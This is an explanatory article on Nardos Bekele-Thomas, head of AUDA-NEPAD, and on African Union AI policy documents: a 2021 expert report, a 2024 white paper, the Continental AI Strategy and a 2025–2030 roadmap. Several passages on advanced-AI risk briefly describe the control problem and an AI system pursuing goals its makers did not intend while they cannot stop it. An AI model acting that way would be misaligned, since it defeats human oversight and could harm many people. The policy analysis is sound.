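# Nardos Bekele-Thomas and AUDA-NEPAD's AI agenda for Africa

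## Bekele-Thomas, her agency and its first AI report

Nardos Bekele-Thomas is an Ethiopian development official who has headed AUDA-NEPAD, the development agency of the African Union (AU), since May 2022. The AU has 55 member states, whose heads of state and government make its main decisions. Its secretariat, the AU Commission, is in Addis Ababa. AUDA-NEPAD is based in Midrand, near Johannesburg, and runs programmes in farming, health, infrastructure, trade and science. Under Bekele-Thomas it has published a white paper on regulating AI and an AI roadmap for 2025 to 2030, and it contributed to the Continental AI Strategy that the AU endorsed in 2024.

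The agency had already begun its work on AI when Bekele-Thomas arrived in May 2022. It had published a long report on the subject with its panel of experts in August 2021, and the AU had set the agency's powers before that.

### Career and appointment

Bekele-Thomas came to the agency after four decades in development work, the later part at the United Nations. The fullest account of her career is the UN Global Compact's biography, *H.E. Madam Nardos Bekele-Thomas*. She holds a master's degree from New York University in economic development, monetary economics and econometrics. In the early 1990s she sat on a presidential advisory group in Benin, where she helped devise an anti-poverty programme, and from 1994 to 1998 she advised the government of Uganda on decentralisation and private business. She later spent more than four years in Kenya as deputy head of the country office of the UN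 Development Programme (UNDP), the UN's main development body. She then returned to Benin and Kenya as UN Resident Coordinator, the official who leads the UN's agencies in a country. In 2016 she was senior director in the office of Ban Ki-moon, then UN Secretary-General, and managed his office and those of his deputy and chief of staff. Her last UN post was Resident Coordinator in South Africa.

The recurring subjects in all this are poverty, small firms, local government, and work for women and young people. Her published biographies list no post in technology policy before 2022.

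The AU summit of 5 and 6 February 2022 endorsed Bekele-Thomas, and she took office on 1 May, according to the United Nations; she gives the same day in a briefing note from AUDA-NEPAD (2023). Some accounts wrongly date her appointment to 2021, possibly because of a 2020 decision in which the African Union kept her predecessor, Ibrahim Assane Mayaki, in place and urged the Commission to find a successor by the summit of early 2021. She is the first woman in the post, and in February 2026 the AU renewed her mandate for another four years, as African Business reported in *AU Assembly endorses AUDA-NEPAD priorities, appoints new HSGOC chair* (2026).

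### What the agency may do

NEPAD, the New Partnership for Africa's Development, began as a programme that African leaders adopted in Lusaka in July 2001. Its founding states were Algeria, Egypt, Nigeria, Senegal and South Africa. The leaders set up a secretariat in South Africa to promote it, and in 2010 the African Union (AU) made that secretariat a planning and coordinating agency within its own structures. The present body dates from July 2018, when the AU's Assembly of heads of state and government adopted the *Decision on the Transformation of the NEPAD Planning and Coordinating Agency*. The decision made the agency the AU's "technical body" with its own legal personality. The AU's Executive Council adopted the agency's statute a year later, in Niger.

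The reform tied the agency to Agenda 2063, the AU's development plan for the fifty years from 2013. The plan sets out seven aspirations, including inclusive growth, political integration, peace and a strong cultural identity. The AU carries it out in five ten-year stages, the second of which runs from 2024 to 2033. The agency manages projects under the plan and measures progress on it with the Commission, so it helps assess some of its own work.

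Bekele-Thomas's agency is supervised by the chairperson of the AU Commission and takes political direction from a committee of 33 member states, represented by their heads of state and government, which reports to the Assembly. Eight of the committee's seats go to the states chairing Africa's regional economic communities (blocs such as ECOWAS in West Africa) and five to each of the AU's five regions. Between the committee's meetings, a steering committee of the leaders' personal representatives deals with the agency. The African Union's *Relatório da 4ª Sessão Extraordinária do Comitê Técnico Especializado* (2019) records a long dispute among justice ministers over whether the agency's statute should name the five founding states.

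In *The African Union Development Agency-NEPAD*, AUDA-NEPAD sets out the two parts of its mandate. The first is to coordinate and execute regional and continental projects. The second is to build up the capacity of member states, advise them, raise money and act as the AU's technical contact for development partners. Neither part lets the agency make rules that member states must follow. If it recommends a licensing regime for AI in hospitals, for example, a government can adopt it, change it or ignore it. To turn a recommendation into AU policy, the agency has to take it through the AU's political bodies, and even then the policy is not national law.

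The agency has clearly grown, but by how much probably depends on what one counts. New African's *From vision to delivery* (September 2026) puts its programme portfolio at around $30m four years earlier and more than $300m now, with a target of $1bn by 2029. The magazine ran the article as partner content, and the figures are the agency's own. African Business, also in partner content, gives the same $30m and $300m figures for "revenue inflows", which measure money coming in rather than the value of programmes under management. Saul Molobi, writing for Jambo Africa, reports that the approved budget rose from $36m in 2020 to $95m in 2025, and that the agency raised more than $300m over three years. On those figures the annual budget grew a little over two and a half times, compared with the tenfold increase in the partner content.

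Bekele-Thomas leads a staff of more than two hundred experts, according to a biography from JICA, Japan's development cooperation agency. AUDA-NEPAD's funders and partners include the European Union, Germany, Japan, the World Bank and the African Development Bank. The most important readers of its AI documents are therefore the donors it needs money from and governments, which it has no power to command.

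### The panel of experts

The AI work began with the African Union High-Level Panel on Emerging Technologies (APET). At a meeting in January 2016, heads of state directed the agency, then under its older name, to set up a system for getting expert advice on which new technologies to adopt and what rules and ethical requirements should go with them. In December 2016 Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, who chaired the AU Commission, appointed ten people to the panel. AUDA-NEPAD's *African Union Commission appoints High Level African Panel* (2016) presents them as a pool of expertise for governments and regional blocs. It also states the aim of responsible regulation that does not put an undue burden on adoption.

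Calestous Juma of Harvard and Yaye Kène Gassama of Cheikh Anta Diop University in Dakar shared the chair. The other eight were:

- Roseanne Diab, head of the Academy of Science of South Africa
- Berhanu Abegaz, head of the African Academy of Sciences
- Francine Ntoumi, who directed a medical research foundation in Congo-Brazzaville
- Abdallah Daar, professor of public health in Toronto
- Oye Ibidapo-Obe, a Nigerian systems engineer and university head
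- Rachel Chikwamba of South Africa's Council for Scientific and Industrial Research
- Shireen Assem, director of an agricultural genetics institute in Egypt
- Karim Maredia of Michigan State University's college of agriculture

The panel was strong in health, farming and the environment. Judging by the members' posts, Ibidapo-Obe was closest to computing. He and Juma have since died. The Commission added two members in April 2022, days before Bekele-Thomas took office. William Wasswa, a Ugandan biomedical engineer, and Abubakar Sani Sambo, a Nigerian professor of mechanical engineering, are on the current list but were not on the first.

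The agency and the Commission jointly provide the panel's secretariat. AUDA-NEPAD's staff play a large part in the work, researching, writing, editing and collecting the experts' contributions, while the panel members are responsible for the conclusions and recommendations. Finished reports go to the chairperson of the Commission, who submits them to the AU summit. Individual governments may also ask the panel for advice, provided the matter concerns regional cooperation.

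The panel chose ten technologies of economic importance to Africa, including AI and water purification. It started with gene drives (genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, here to control malaria), farm drones and small electricity grids. The heads of state endorsed its recommendations on those three in January 2018, which shows that an expert report can lead to an AU decision. AI was in the next batch of technologies the panel took up.

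### AI for Africa

APET's *AI for Africa* appeared in August 2021, while Mayaki still ran the agency and fifteen months before ChatGPT's release. Nineteen people researched and drafted it. Most were academics, several of them AI researchers at South African universities, and six were agency staff. According to a notice at the front, the findings are the authors' own and do not necessarily represent the views of the agency or of member states. The agenda Bekele-Thomas inherited was therefore expert advice published by the agency.

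APET makes an economic argument. It cites projections that AI could double the growth rate of African economies by 2035, and reasons that even a fraction of that would do much to reduce poverty. Doubling growth from 3% to 6% a year would leave an economy nearly 80% larger after ten years, instead of about a third larger. The executive summary rests its case on this projection without naming anyone who made it. The panel argues that the gains will come only if governments build skills and infrastructure and adopt legal and ethical rules that fit African conditions. It warns that copying frameworks from richer countries would miss Africa's own needs and opportunities.

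Most of the detail is in the survey of existing uses, which covers agriculture, mining, manufacturing, health, energy, education, finance, cultural heritage and public services. The most developed example is FarmDrive, a credit-scoring service for smallholders. Less than 1% of bank lending in Africa goes to agriculture, by the panel's figures, partly because banks have no affordable way to judge whether a small farmer will repay. Farmers register with FarmDrive by text message and record their income and expenses in its application. A machine-learning model combines those records with other data to assess a farmer's credit, and the farmer then receives the loan through the mobile payment service M-PESA.

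Rocketmine replaced aircraft surveys of mines with drones and software that analyses their photographs. Managers at one South African coal mine now get new data every twelve-hour shift instead of twice a month. Data Prophet, a South African firm, predicts defects in factory production. Envisionit Deep AI reads children's chest X-rays and ranks patients by urgency, in a region short of radiologists.

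These cases show that African firms were building and selling AI products by 2021, but they are much weaker evidence that the products worked. The FarmDrive case, for example, describes the service's "potential" but gives no repayment rates and no comparison with farmers who did not use it. The panel reports a 50% rise in the availability of medical supplies in Kenya without giving a source or explaining how the rise was measured. One of its health examples, a records system for cancer patients in Uganda, comes from Global Auto Systems. AUDA-NEPAD's page on the panel names Wasswa as the company's chief executive. He helped draft the report, but the passage does not mention this link. The panel also contradicts itself on farming. It says in an early chapter that AI is unavailable outside government and research bodies because drones and other equipment cost too much, but in a later chapter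 it lists start-ups already selling it.

The treatment of risk is also uneven. The panel writes that "unemployment and inequality are the greatest dangers" of AI in the short to medium term, and it repeats predictions that millions of field workers could lose their jobs. In a later section on myths, it finds very little evidence that mass unemployment is likely and points to earlier industrial revolutions, which created new jobs as they destroyed old ones. These views are compatible, since the greatest danger may still be unlikely, but the panel never reconciles them, and a labour minister could come away with either one. In its historical argument, the panel also offers little on whether new jobs would appear in the same places and soon enough. That question matters most in Africa, where agriculture employs more than 65% of the workforce by the panel's own count.

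On more advanced AI, the panel dismisses "doomsday scenarios" as "fictional". It then spends several pages on artificial general intelligence, meaning a machine able to learn any intellectual task that a human can, and sets out the case for concern fairly. It quotes Stephen Hawking on the world's indifference to the risk and explains the control problem, how to build a system that keeps behaving well as it becomes more capable than its makers. It also cites sceptics such as the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared the worry to fear of overpopulation on Mars. For timing it relies on polls from 2012 and 2013, in which the median expert gave a 50% chance of such a machine existing by some date between 2040 and 2050. None of this supports calling the scenarios fictional. The panel makes a better argument in passing, that governments need policies urgently because breakthroughs are hard to predict.

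The report's ethical discussion is stronger on nearer-term uses. Software that predicts crime could lead police to target innocent people, though the panel thinks a well-made system might reduce human bias. Tools that scan social media or monitor large gatherings are open to police abuse and threaten privacy. The panel argues that the obstacles in medicine are now less technical than legal, ethical and psychological, and that both doctors and patients will have to trust the system. It is also concerned about who builds the technology, since women make up less than 22% of people in AI-related fields. A chapter on social and cultural questions covers fairness in machine learning, moral responsibility for what machines do, and the use of AI by courts. The policy chapter proposes five guiding principles, including "African solutions to African problems".

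The report recommends that at least 30 African countries should have AI-specific policies within five years. At the time, the panel could name only Kenya as having set up a task force for a national strategy. The report also says that the continent could train 400 PhDs in AI, data science and related fields in the same five years, and that every country should have an AI centre of excellence by 2030. The executive summary gives no cost estimates for any of these.

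The closing chapter groups the panel's advice under six headings. Five are mainly for national governments:

- build AI infrastructure
- support awareness, education and research
- develop tools, standards and platforms
- design policy and regulation
- set aside money for national AI initiatives

The sixth calls for a new AU institute to coordinate and support national AI strategies. The member states would have to decide whether to found it, since neither the panel nor the agency had the authority to do so.

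## The white paper on regulating and adopting AI

The agency's second long document on AI, *Regulation and Responsible Adoption of AI for Africa*, is a white paper, a public body's account of policy options before any become law. In it, AUDA-NEPAD (2024) and the panel recommend a continental AI fund, several new institutions and light regulation in which binding law comes last.

### Authors and status

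The white paper names 39 authors. It first lists the panel's ten members, chaired by Yaye Kène Gassama, and then the eight members of the panel's secretariat, of whom five are agency staff, two are from the AU Commission and one is from the University of Johannesburg. A further list has 27 AI experts and researchers, including five members of the secretariat and one panel member, William Wasswa. The newcomers include Vukosi Marivate of the University of Pretoria, Kathleen Siminyu of the Mozilla Foundation and Chinasa Okolo, then at Cornell University. They brought far more knowledge of AI than the panel of 2016 had. Bekele-Thomas is not on any of the lists.

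The agency's 2021 report carried a notice that its findings were the authors' own. According to the white paper's notice, however, the agency's and the panel's "roles and opinions are used interchangeably", so a reader cannot tell the panel's advice from the agency's position.

The white paper is dated June 2023, but AUDA-NEPAD did not unveil it until 29 February 2024, at an online event where it also presented a companion roadmap. Barbara Glover, a programme officer at the agency, said at the event that the work had taken two years, and she invited experts worldwide to review both documents. There were more than 50 contributors, according to the agency's account of the event, *Taking A Continental Leap Towards A Technologically Empowered Africa*.

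Canada's International Development Research Centre (IDRC), a public body that funds research in poorer countries, supported the project. According to IDRC's *Towards an Africa-wide strategy for artificial intelligence*, the agency planned to collect comments from policymakers, funders, technology companies and academics over the following months. One circulating copy of the white paper has April 2024 on its first page and a blank where the ISBN should be, which suggests it is a draft.

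It is unclear whether the agency ever issued a final version. According to Digital Watch's *(AU) Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the AU's Executive Council endorsed a Continental AI Strategy in July 2024, but that is a separate document. The two are easy to confuse because the white paper's front matter also describes the paper as "This Continental Strategy". The same description appears in APET's *Roadmap*, which shares the white paper's subtitle.

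### Priorities, new bodies and money

The white paper's advice covers five areas: skills, infrastructure and data, an enabling environment (mostly law and policy), the AI economy, and partnerships. The agency and IDRC add monitoring and evaluation as a sixth. In a 2022 index of governments' readiness for AI by the consultancy Oxford Insights, sub-Saharan Africa scored 29.38 out of 100 and North Africa 38.59, both below the world average of 44.61.

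The white paper is most concrete on infrastructure. By its figures, a smartphone costs 45% of an average month's income in sub-Saharan Africa, and companies store up to 80% of African data outside the continent. The experts consulted doubted that new data centres would be practical until governments dealt with unreliable electricity. One of the paper's more original recommendations is that communities whose data go into AI systems should receive a share of the proceeds.

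The white paper proposes three continental bodies. An African AI Research Institute would work across several countries on research, training and legal questions such as privacy. An African Digital Entrepreneurial Institute would support small firms. A Strategy Committee for AI Partnerships and the Economy, set up by the AU or the agency, would monitor AI projects across the continent and broker deals between local and foreign partners.

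The white paper also proposes an African Union AI Fund of US$100 million over five years. Start-ups would receive 70% of it, and the other 30% would go to research in start-ups and universities. The fund would spend an average of $20 million a year, or about $364,000 for each of the 55 member states (roughly $255,000 for start-ups and $109,000 for research), though it would choose projects rather than pay every state equally.

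The fund's $14 million a year for start-ups would have more than doubled the money available to African AI companies in 2019 and 2020, when they raised $11.27 million and $11.63 million, according to the white paper. By January 2022, however, the Tunisian company InstaDeep alone had secured $100 million, as much as the fund would spend in five years. The white paper also presents France's €1.5 billion investment in AI as a model. Its executive summary does not say who would pay for the African fund.

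The paper contains errors and inconsistencies, and its figures need checking before anyone relies on them. It gives the accounting firm PwC's 2017 forecast of AI's value to the world economy in 2030 as $15.7 trillion in one chapter and $115.7 trillion in another. It reports that venture capital in South Africa grew from $77 million in 2017 to $1.3 billion in 2022 and calls this 42% a year, but the annual rate is about 76%. One passage attributes MomConnect, a health service for pregnant women, to South Africa's health department, while another says it reaches a million women in Kenya. A passage on intellectual property uses "I argue", although the paper has 39 authors.

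### Four ways to regulate

Section 6.3, on regulation, begins with ethical principles. The white paper advises each country to base these on its own constitution and on international lists such as UNESCO's. It adds that principles alone do not guarantee ethical AI, so governments also need ways to put them into practice, and it describes four. An invented program that looks for tuberculosis in chest X-rays at rural clinics can illustrate each one.

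Under **self-regulation**, an industry writes its own code of conduct. The white paper supports this because firms can revise a code faster than a parliament can amend a law, and because a code for one sector can turn a broad principle into specific duties. For example, makers of X-ray software might agree that a clinician must confirm every result and that each firm will publish its error rates, but the agreement would not bind firms that stayed out of it.

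**Standards and certification** add an outside check. A standards body sets requirements, and a certifier tests the product or verifies the maker's own assessment. A standard might require the X-ray program to find at least 90 of every 100 tuberculosis cases in images from local clinics. The certificate would matter only if buyers asked for it, as a health ministry could in its purchasing rules.

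A **statute** makes duties binding and sets penalties for breaching them. A parliament could ban the sale of uncertified diagnostic software and decide who compensates a patient whose tuberculosis the software missed.

A **regulatory sandbox** is a time-limited trial supervised by a regulator. The idea comes from financial services. The company and the regulator agree on a test plan in advance. A program that reads X-rays, for example, might run in ten clinics for six months while a radiologist rereads every image. The regulator could then use the results to write permanent rules. Mauritius offers a sandbox licence for AI activities that its existing rules do not cover.

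The authors do not treat the four as equals. In their view a government should regulate only after noting a particular concern, and only if it cannot deal with that concern "dynamically through the marketplace and soft law", meaning voluntary codes and guidelines. They name three areas where binding law is probably the only option:

- copyright and patents on software
- rules on investment, technology transfer and accountability
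- unfair competition

These are mostly commercial matters, and they do not include patient safety. The white paper raises the question of who is liable when an AI system injures someone, but leaves each country to answer it.

The X-ray program shows why waiting is dangerous. Patients cannot see how often it misses tuberculosis, so they have no reason to go to another clinic. A run of untreated cases might be the first sign that a voluntary code had failed.

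The white paper draws lessons from the EU, the United States and Singapore. It describes the 2021 proposal for the EU's AI Act, which bans some uses of AI, sets binding requirements for high-risk ones and leaves the rest to voluntary codes. The American example is a 2022 bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which would require large companies, such as those with a turnover above $50 million or data on more than a million people, to assess the impact of automated systems that make critical decisions.

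Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework, first issued in 2019, is voluntary. A company judges how likely and severe any harm would be, then chooses how closely people should oversee the system. A person may make every decision with the AI's advice, supervise and step in when something goes wrong, or leave the system to run alone. A self-assessment guide helps the company compare its practice with the framework.

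The main lesson the white paper draws is that lighter regulation costs less. The EU spares low-risk products the expense of compliance, and Singapore's voluntary approach saves money for companies and regulators alike. But Singapore's government developed the framework itself, with help from industry, and that takes skilled officials. The white paper lists shortages of money, data and expertise among the main obstacles to regulating AI in Africa. The EU and American examples also conflict with its general rule, since both put binding duties on the most consequential uses, which would very likely include a program that diagnoses tuberculosis.

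### Weak laws and powerful companies

The preference for self-regulation is also hard to reconcile with the white paper's account of African law. Just over half of African countries had privacy laws, and by June 2020 only eight had ratified the AU's convention on cybersecurity and personal data. As of September 2022, Mauritius was the only African country with AI-specific legislation, which covered only the licensing of AI-enabled investment services.

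The authors are just as worried about foreign companies. They write that "Big Tech foreign monopolies" dominate the continent and keep small local firms out of the market. By evading domestic laws, they argue, these companies also weaken governments' ability to protect their citizens. China is the largest exporter of AI-driven technology to Africa. By May 2021, forty African countries had signed agreements under its Belt and Road Initiative, which has brought surveillance cameras and 5G networks to many cities.

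A voluntary code works best when companies fear a regulator or losing customers. A dominant foreign company in a country with weak privacy law has little reason to fear either. Section 6.3 also calls for "industry-led AI Councils" to oversee responsible use and help write policy, but the largest companies on such a council could end up supervising themselves. Section 6.5 contains a better design, in which the council's members come from government, universities, business and civil society.

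There is still a reasonable case for their preference. A government without inspectors gains little from a strict law, and the white paper warns that overregulation can invite political abuse. About 41% of Africa's AI start-ups have fewer than ten employees, by the paper's count, and would struggle with the paperwork that strict rules require, which a multinational can hand to its legal department.

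On particular problems, though, the white paper repeatedly calls for binding rules. It recommends that the AU require companies such as Google, Facebook and Apple to open offices or laboratories in Africa, that labour law protect people who work through apps such as Uber and Bolt Food, and that people have legal protection against algorithmic discrimination. These recommendations are a better guide for legislators than the general rule in section 6.3, because they impose duties where harm is likely or the company is powerful.

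### Bias and "myths" about AI

The white paper contradicts itself on bias. Its list of AI's benefits includes the claim that AI "can make unbiased decisions", in a sentence that breaks off before giving the reason. Elsewhere it warns that tools developed outside Africa may discriminate against Africans, and that facial recognition is less accurate for women and people of colour. It also explains how bias can arise unintentionally. Apartheid planners pushed marginalised people into remote areas of South Africa with poor schools and few jobs, so an algorithm that uses a person's address can reproduce the old discrimination even if it is never given their race. This explanation is more convincing than the claim about unbiased decisions, but an official who read only the list of benefits would come away with the opposite view.

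Section 2.3 lists myths about AI. One is that AI will replace all human jobs, which the authors call a "justifiable" myth before conceding that the threat exists. Another is that robots will enslave people after "robotic terminators" conquer humankind. They dismiss this mainly on the grounds that machines cannot think the way human beings do "and will hardly learn to do so". Earlier in the section, they argue that AI cannot operate entirely on its own because people have to supply its data and define the situations it learns from.

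Section 2.4 of the white paper discusses the singularity, a hypothetical point at which AI's growth escapes human control. It classes the fear that this would wipe out humanity as a misconception, and attributes the fear to AI's rapid progress and the difficulty of building ethics into machines. But if it really is difficult to give a powerful system good values, that is a reason to take the fear seriously. The section also claims that AI cannot "think outside the box", using the example of Quill, a program that writes company earnings reports from data someone has given it. Quill was already a dated example in June 2023, and the writers knew of newer systems, since they recommend AI councils to advise governments on developments such as ChatGPT.

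The argument about human thinking is weak in any case, because an AI system would not need to think as people do to cause a catastrophe. It would need to plan and act competently over long periods, in pursuit of something its makers did not want, while they were unable to stop it. AI systems are now much closer to meeting the first of these conditions. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in March 2025 that the best models could complete, about half the time, tasks that take skilled people about an hour, and that the length of tasks they could complete was growing rapidly. Most of these were software tasks, and AI agents now often finish much longer ones. People still set the tasks, and this progress does not show that AI will turn against anyone, but it does show that the paper was wrong to treat AI's dependence on human guidance as a lasting safeguard.

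The panel's 2021 report at least set out both sides of this question, whereas the white paper gives it one short paragraph, in section 2.3. A later section is headed "AI risk, safety, and long-term development", but the risks it covers are bias, privacy and job losses.

### Passages shared with a European text

Parts of the executive summary and introduction follow the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) almost word for word, with "Africa" in place of "Europe". No reference appears beside these passages.

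| European Commission, February 2020 | AUDA-NEPAD, dated June 2023 |
|---|---|
| "This is a chance for Europe, given its strong attachment to values" | "This is a chance for Africa, given its strong attachment to values" |
| "A common European approach to AI is necessary to reach sufficient scale" | "A common African approach to AI is necessary to reach sufficient scale" |
| "the most attractive, secure and dynamic data-agile economy in the world" | "an attractive, secure, and dynamic data-agile economy" |

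Some of the borrowed phrases do not fit the African context. Both texts warn of "fragmentation of the single market". The EU has a single market, but the African text calls the continent's free trade agreement "a good starting point" towards one. Both also mention a "Commission Report accompanying this White Paper". In the European text this is a European Commission report on safety and liability, and the African text keeps the words without identifying any report of its own.

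The European Commission invited readers to react to its options and contribute to "the Commission's future decision-making". The agency changed the meaning by inviting readers to implement the recommendations instead, but it kept the words about the Commission, which could refer to the AU Commission. The sentence no longer reads as an invitation to disagree, although the agency was about to ask for comments.

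The last sentence of the executive summary also matches, word for word, Wahl's (2020) description of the European paper in *Commission*, a news item for the European law journal *eucrim*. The sentence may have come from a third text in both cases.

The borrowing is embarrassing for a panel that warned governments in 2021 against copying richer countries' frameworks, but it does not show whether the advice is good. The matching passages mostly state general aims, and the preference for self-regulation is closer to Singapore's approach than to the EU's.

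### Reception and a second white paper

Early reactions were hopeful. CIPESA (2024), a Ugandan organisation that works on internet policy in Africa, described African responses to AI as disparate and expected the white paper to bring "greater policy coherence". It made this forecast in March 2024, within weeks of the unveiling. IDRC, which had supported the work, presented the paper as a possible template for countries that need help with their own policies.

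A second white paper, on AI and the future of work in Africa, followed that summer. Digital Policy Alert's *African Union Development Agency adopted white paper for AI* attributes it to the agency and dates its adoption to 4 June 2024. The white paper covers fair labour practices, ethical governance and African control over data.

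## The Continental AI Strategy and the agency's roadmap

The African Union Commission produced the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), the AU's policy on AI, and Bekele-Thomas's agency had only a small part in writing it. The AU's Executive Council, made up of member states' ministers, endorsed the strategy in Accra on 18 and 19 July 2024. Amani Abou-Zeid, then the Commission's commissioner for infrastructure and energy, led the drafting. The acknowledgements name about 45 contributors from the Commission, regional blocs, UN agencies and elsewhere, three of whom (Lukovi Seke, Kudakwashe Dandajena and Mercy Fomundam) worked for the agency. Agency experts also sat on the task force that guided the work.

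Seven months later, the agency published its own roadmap, in which it presents itself as the lead body for implementing AI policy.

### Two groups, one strategy

For about two years, two groups within the AU worked towards a continental AI strategy. The first answered to the ministers responsible for information technology, who asked member states at a 2019 meeting in Sharm El Sheikh to form a working group on AI, which Egypt chaired. The second was the agency and its panel. In May 2022, the month Bekele-Thomas took office, the agency and the panel were reported to be overseeing the drafting. In *Strategy as Governance*, the legal scholars Yilma and Wodajo (2025) found it unclear whether this drafting was part of the ministers' process or separate.

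| Date | Ministers and Commission | Agency and panel |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ministers request a working group | |
| February 2021 | Working group first meets | |
| August 2021 | | Panel publishes *AI for Africa* |
| May 2022 | | News emerges of a strategy in preparation |
| November 2023 | Ministers approve a conceptual framework | |
| Early 2024 | Executive Council tells the Commission to write the strategy | Agency unveils its white paper and a draft roadmap |
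| April and May 2024 | Commission consults online and produces a full draft | |
| July 2024 | Executive Council endorses the strategy | |
| February 2025 | | Agency releases its roadmap for 2025 to 2030 |

The Executive Council settled the matter in early 2024 by giving the job to the Commission. AUDA-NEPAD seems to have seen its own work as material for the AU's text, since it subtitled its draft roadmap "Contributing towards a continental AU strategy on AI". At the front of the draft, it repeated the disclaimer from its 2021 report.

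There is little sign that the Commission used this material. Nobody named in the draft roadmap is among the strategy's listed contributors. The strategy's review of earlier African initiatives covers the panel's 2021 report but omits the white paper. The two texts share themes, such as skills, local data and regulatory sandboxes, but most AI policies include those.

Yilma and Wodajo call the Commission's process "rushed and opaque" and date most of the strategy's text to between April and July 2024. The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024), from May, also shows signs of haste. It gives the cost of the regional programmes as a placeholder, "ZZZ million", and schedules a midterm review for 2007. The final text corrects the date to 2027 and omits the cost.

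### Regulation

The strategy begins with binding law, which the white paper treated as a last resort. It recommends that governments first enforce their existing laws on data protection, consumer rights, competition and cybersecurity, and amend them where AI causes new harms. Governments should then look for gaps in areas such as protection for gig workers, standards for public bodies that buy AI, and approval of AI as a medical device. Device approval would cover the X-ray program for tuberculosis, which fell outside the white paper's short list of areas for binding law.

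Several of the strategy's other proposals go well beyond self-regulation:

- independent national institutions that enforce standards and offer redress to people whose rights an AI system violates
- public registers of the AI systems in use, with the people they may affect and how to complain
- a regional ethics board to review research groups' plans for new large-scale systems

Both documents include sandboxes. The white paper calls for industry-led councils, while the AU strategy calls for councils drawn from all interested groups. The strategy omits the white paper's research institute, entrepreneurial institute and strategy committee. In place of the white paper's AI fund, it mentions a regional fund "for responsible AI development" but gives no amount.

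Most of this was already in the May draft. Between May and July the drafters mainly changed the institutions. They replaced a planned regional AI observatory with an advisory board that would do much the same work. The draft had also proposed an African Alliance on AI, a political bloc that would speak for the continent in global debates. The final text replaces it with a coordination mechanism under the Commission's oversight, which gives the Commission more control.

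Some of the smaller edits weakened the text. Unlike the draft's summary, the final one no longer lists freedom of expression among the things AI could promote, names ethnic minorities among the groups at risk of discrimination, or calls for an AI start-up sector that checks its effects on human rights. The strategy's guiding principles still rule out discrimination by ethnic origin. A proposal for visa-free travel for people with AI skills became "facilitating movement".

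The drafters also added three foreign models to the passage on best practice: the EU's AI Act, Canada's AI and Data Act and a "UK Artificial Intelligence Regulation". Only the EU's act was law. Yilma and Wodajo point out that Canada had not enacted its bill and that the UK had not formally introduced any such regulation.

### Safety

The strategy gives safety more weight than the white paper did, but defines it narrowly. It counts a system as safe and secure if unauthorised people cannot get into it, it does not leak data, and any breaches are found and contained quickly. A program that reads X-rays could meet this definition and still miss half the tuberculosis cases. The definition also doesn't cover systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend.

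The African Union took its list of threats from a British government paper on generative AI. They are cyberattacks and scams, synthetic media that erode trust in politics, and physical dangers as AI becomes part of infrastructure and weapons. The strategy adds a military example in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict, so one side raises its guard. The other side sees this and does the same, and the false prediction starts to come true.

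In response, the AU plans a centre of excellence to study the risks, an annual conference on AI safety and security, and an expert group on AI, peace and security.

The white paper had dismissed extreme risks, but the AU's strategy treats them as an open question. It recommends that the Commission lead Africa's part in global debates on "future planetary and existential risks of AI", and it calls for African-led research on long-term risks. Both mentions are brief, and neither comes with a budget.

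### What endorsement means

Endorsement did not make the strategy law. AU conventions bind the states that ratify them, but states do not ratify strategies, so a government that never writes a national AI policy breaks no rule and faces no penalty. Even conventions can take years to come into force. The AU adopted its convention on cybersecurity and personal data in 2014, and it took effect only in June 2023.

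In its decision, the Executive Council only "requested" that member states support the strategy's implementation, have their diplomats at the UN argue for its main recommendations, and take an active part in global talks on AI. The strategy leaves member states with the "ultimate and critical responsibility" for applying it.

It gives the agency no task by name. The agency falls under the heading of "Implementing Agencies", which share a "central role" with the AU's specialised institutions, the regional blocs and development partners. The work the strategy lists for this large group is:

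- research on AI's social, economic and cultural effects and on its safety
- a knowledge base of AI projects that help development
- events on AI
- a profile of the risks AI poses to Africa
- monitoring of the strategy's main recommendations

The strategy also expects these agencies to need training before they can do it. The Commission's assignments are more specific: to write a five-year implementation plan, raise money, run the safety conference and take an inventory of African research centres working on AI.

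The AU set out a timetable in two phases. In 2025 and 2026 it would create governance frameworks, help states write strategies, raise money, set up the advisory board and choose the centres of excellence. After a review in 2027, the core projects would start in 2028.

### The roadmap

The agency released its *AI Roadmap for Africa 2025-2030* in February 2025, on the sidelines of the AU summit in Addis Ababa. The 2024 draft ran to 2033, but the released version ends in 2030, as the Continental AI Strategy does. It also omits the draft's research institute, entrepreneurial institute, strategy committee and disclaimer. The roadmap does not name Bekele-Thomas.

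AUDA-NEPAD calls the roadmap a "complementary resource" to the strategy. Its summary describes five pillars, but the contents page and the chapters have six:

1. skills and education
2. infrastructure and data
3. development and deployment, which includes regulation
4. a good economic climate for AI
5. partnerships
6. monitoring and evaluation

The summary arrives at five by folding investment, which belongs to the fourth pillar, into partnerships.

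The first phase, from 2025 to 2027, is for national rules, university courses, an investment fund and trials of AI in farming, schools and health care. From 2028 to 2030, governments would extend AI across public services and trade. After 2030, the agency hopes Africa will lead the world in ethical AI.

The second phase carries the most risk to citizens. It includes "predictive governance" in justice and taxation, and digital identity systems that combine biometric checks with AI. The panel warned in 2021 about software that predicts crime, yet safeguards appear only in the last of six listed actions, which promises compliance frameworks to monitor fairness, bias and transparency.

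Kenya's experience suggests that such a promise needs a strong regulator behind it. The country already had the kind of law that the strategy recommends, the 2019 Data Protection Act, when Worldcoin used biometric data to build a digital identity system there. Grace Mutung'u, Aaron Martin and Magdalena Brewczynska studied the case. According to Yilma and Wodajo's summary of their findings, the company committed several breaches of the Act, and the authorities had trouble enforcing it, particularly on the processing and deletion of data.

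On regulation, the roadmap falls between the white paper and the strategy. The agency still favours self-regulation and industry certification, but now as a complement to legislation. It also encourages governments to sort AI uses into high, medium and low risk and to regulate each level differently. The roadmap does not give criteria for the three levels or the duties that go with each, so a health ministry could not tell from it how to classify the X-ray program or what to require of the program's maker.

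### Who does what

The roadmap assigns the agency a much larger role than the strategy does. The agency would be the "primary coordinating agency" for carrying out AI policy, raising money and monitoring progress. The Commission and the regional blocs would harmonise policy across countries, national governments would pass and enforce the rules, and companies and universities would do the research.

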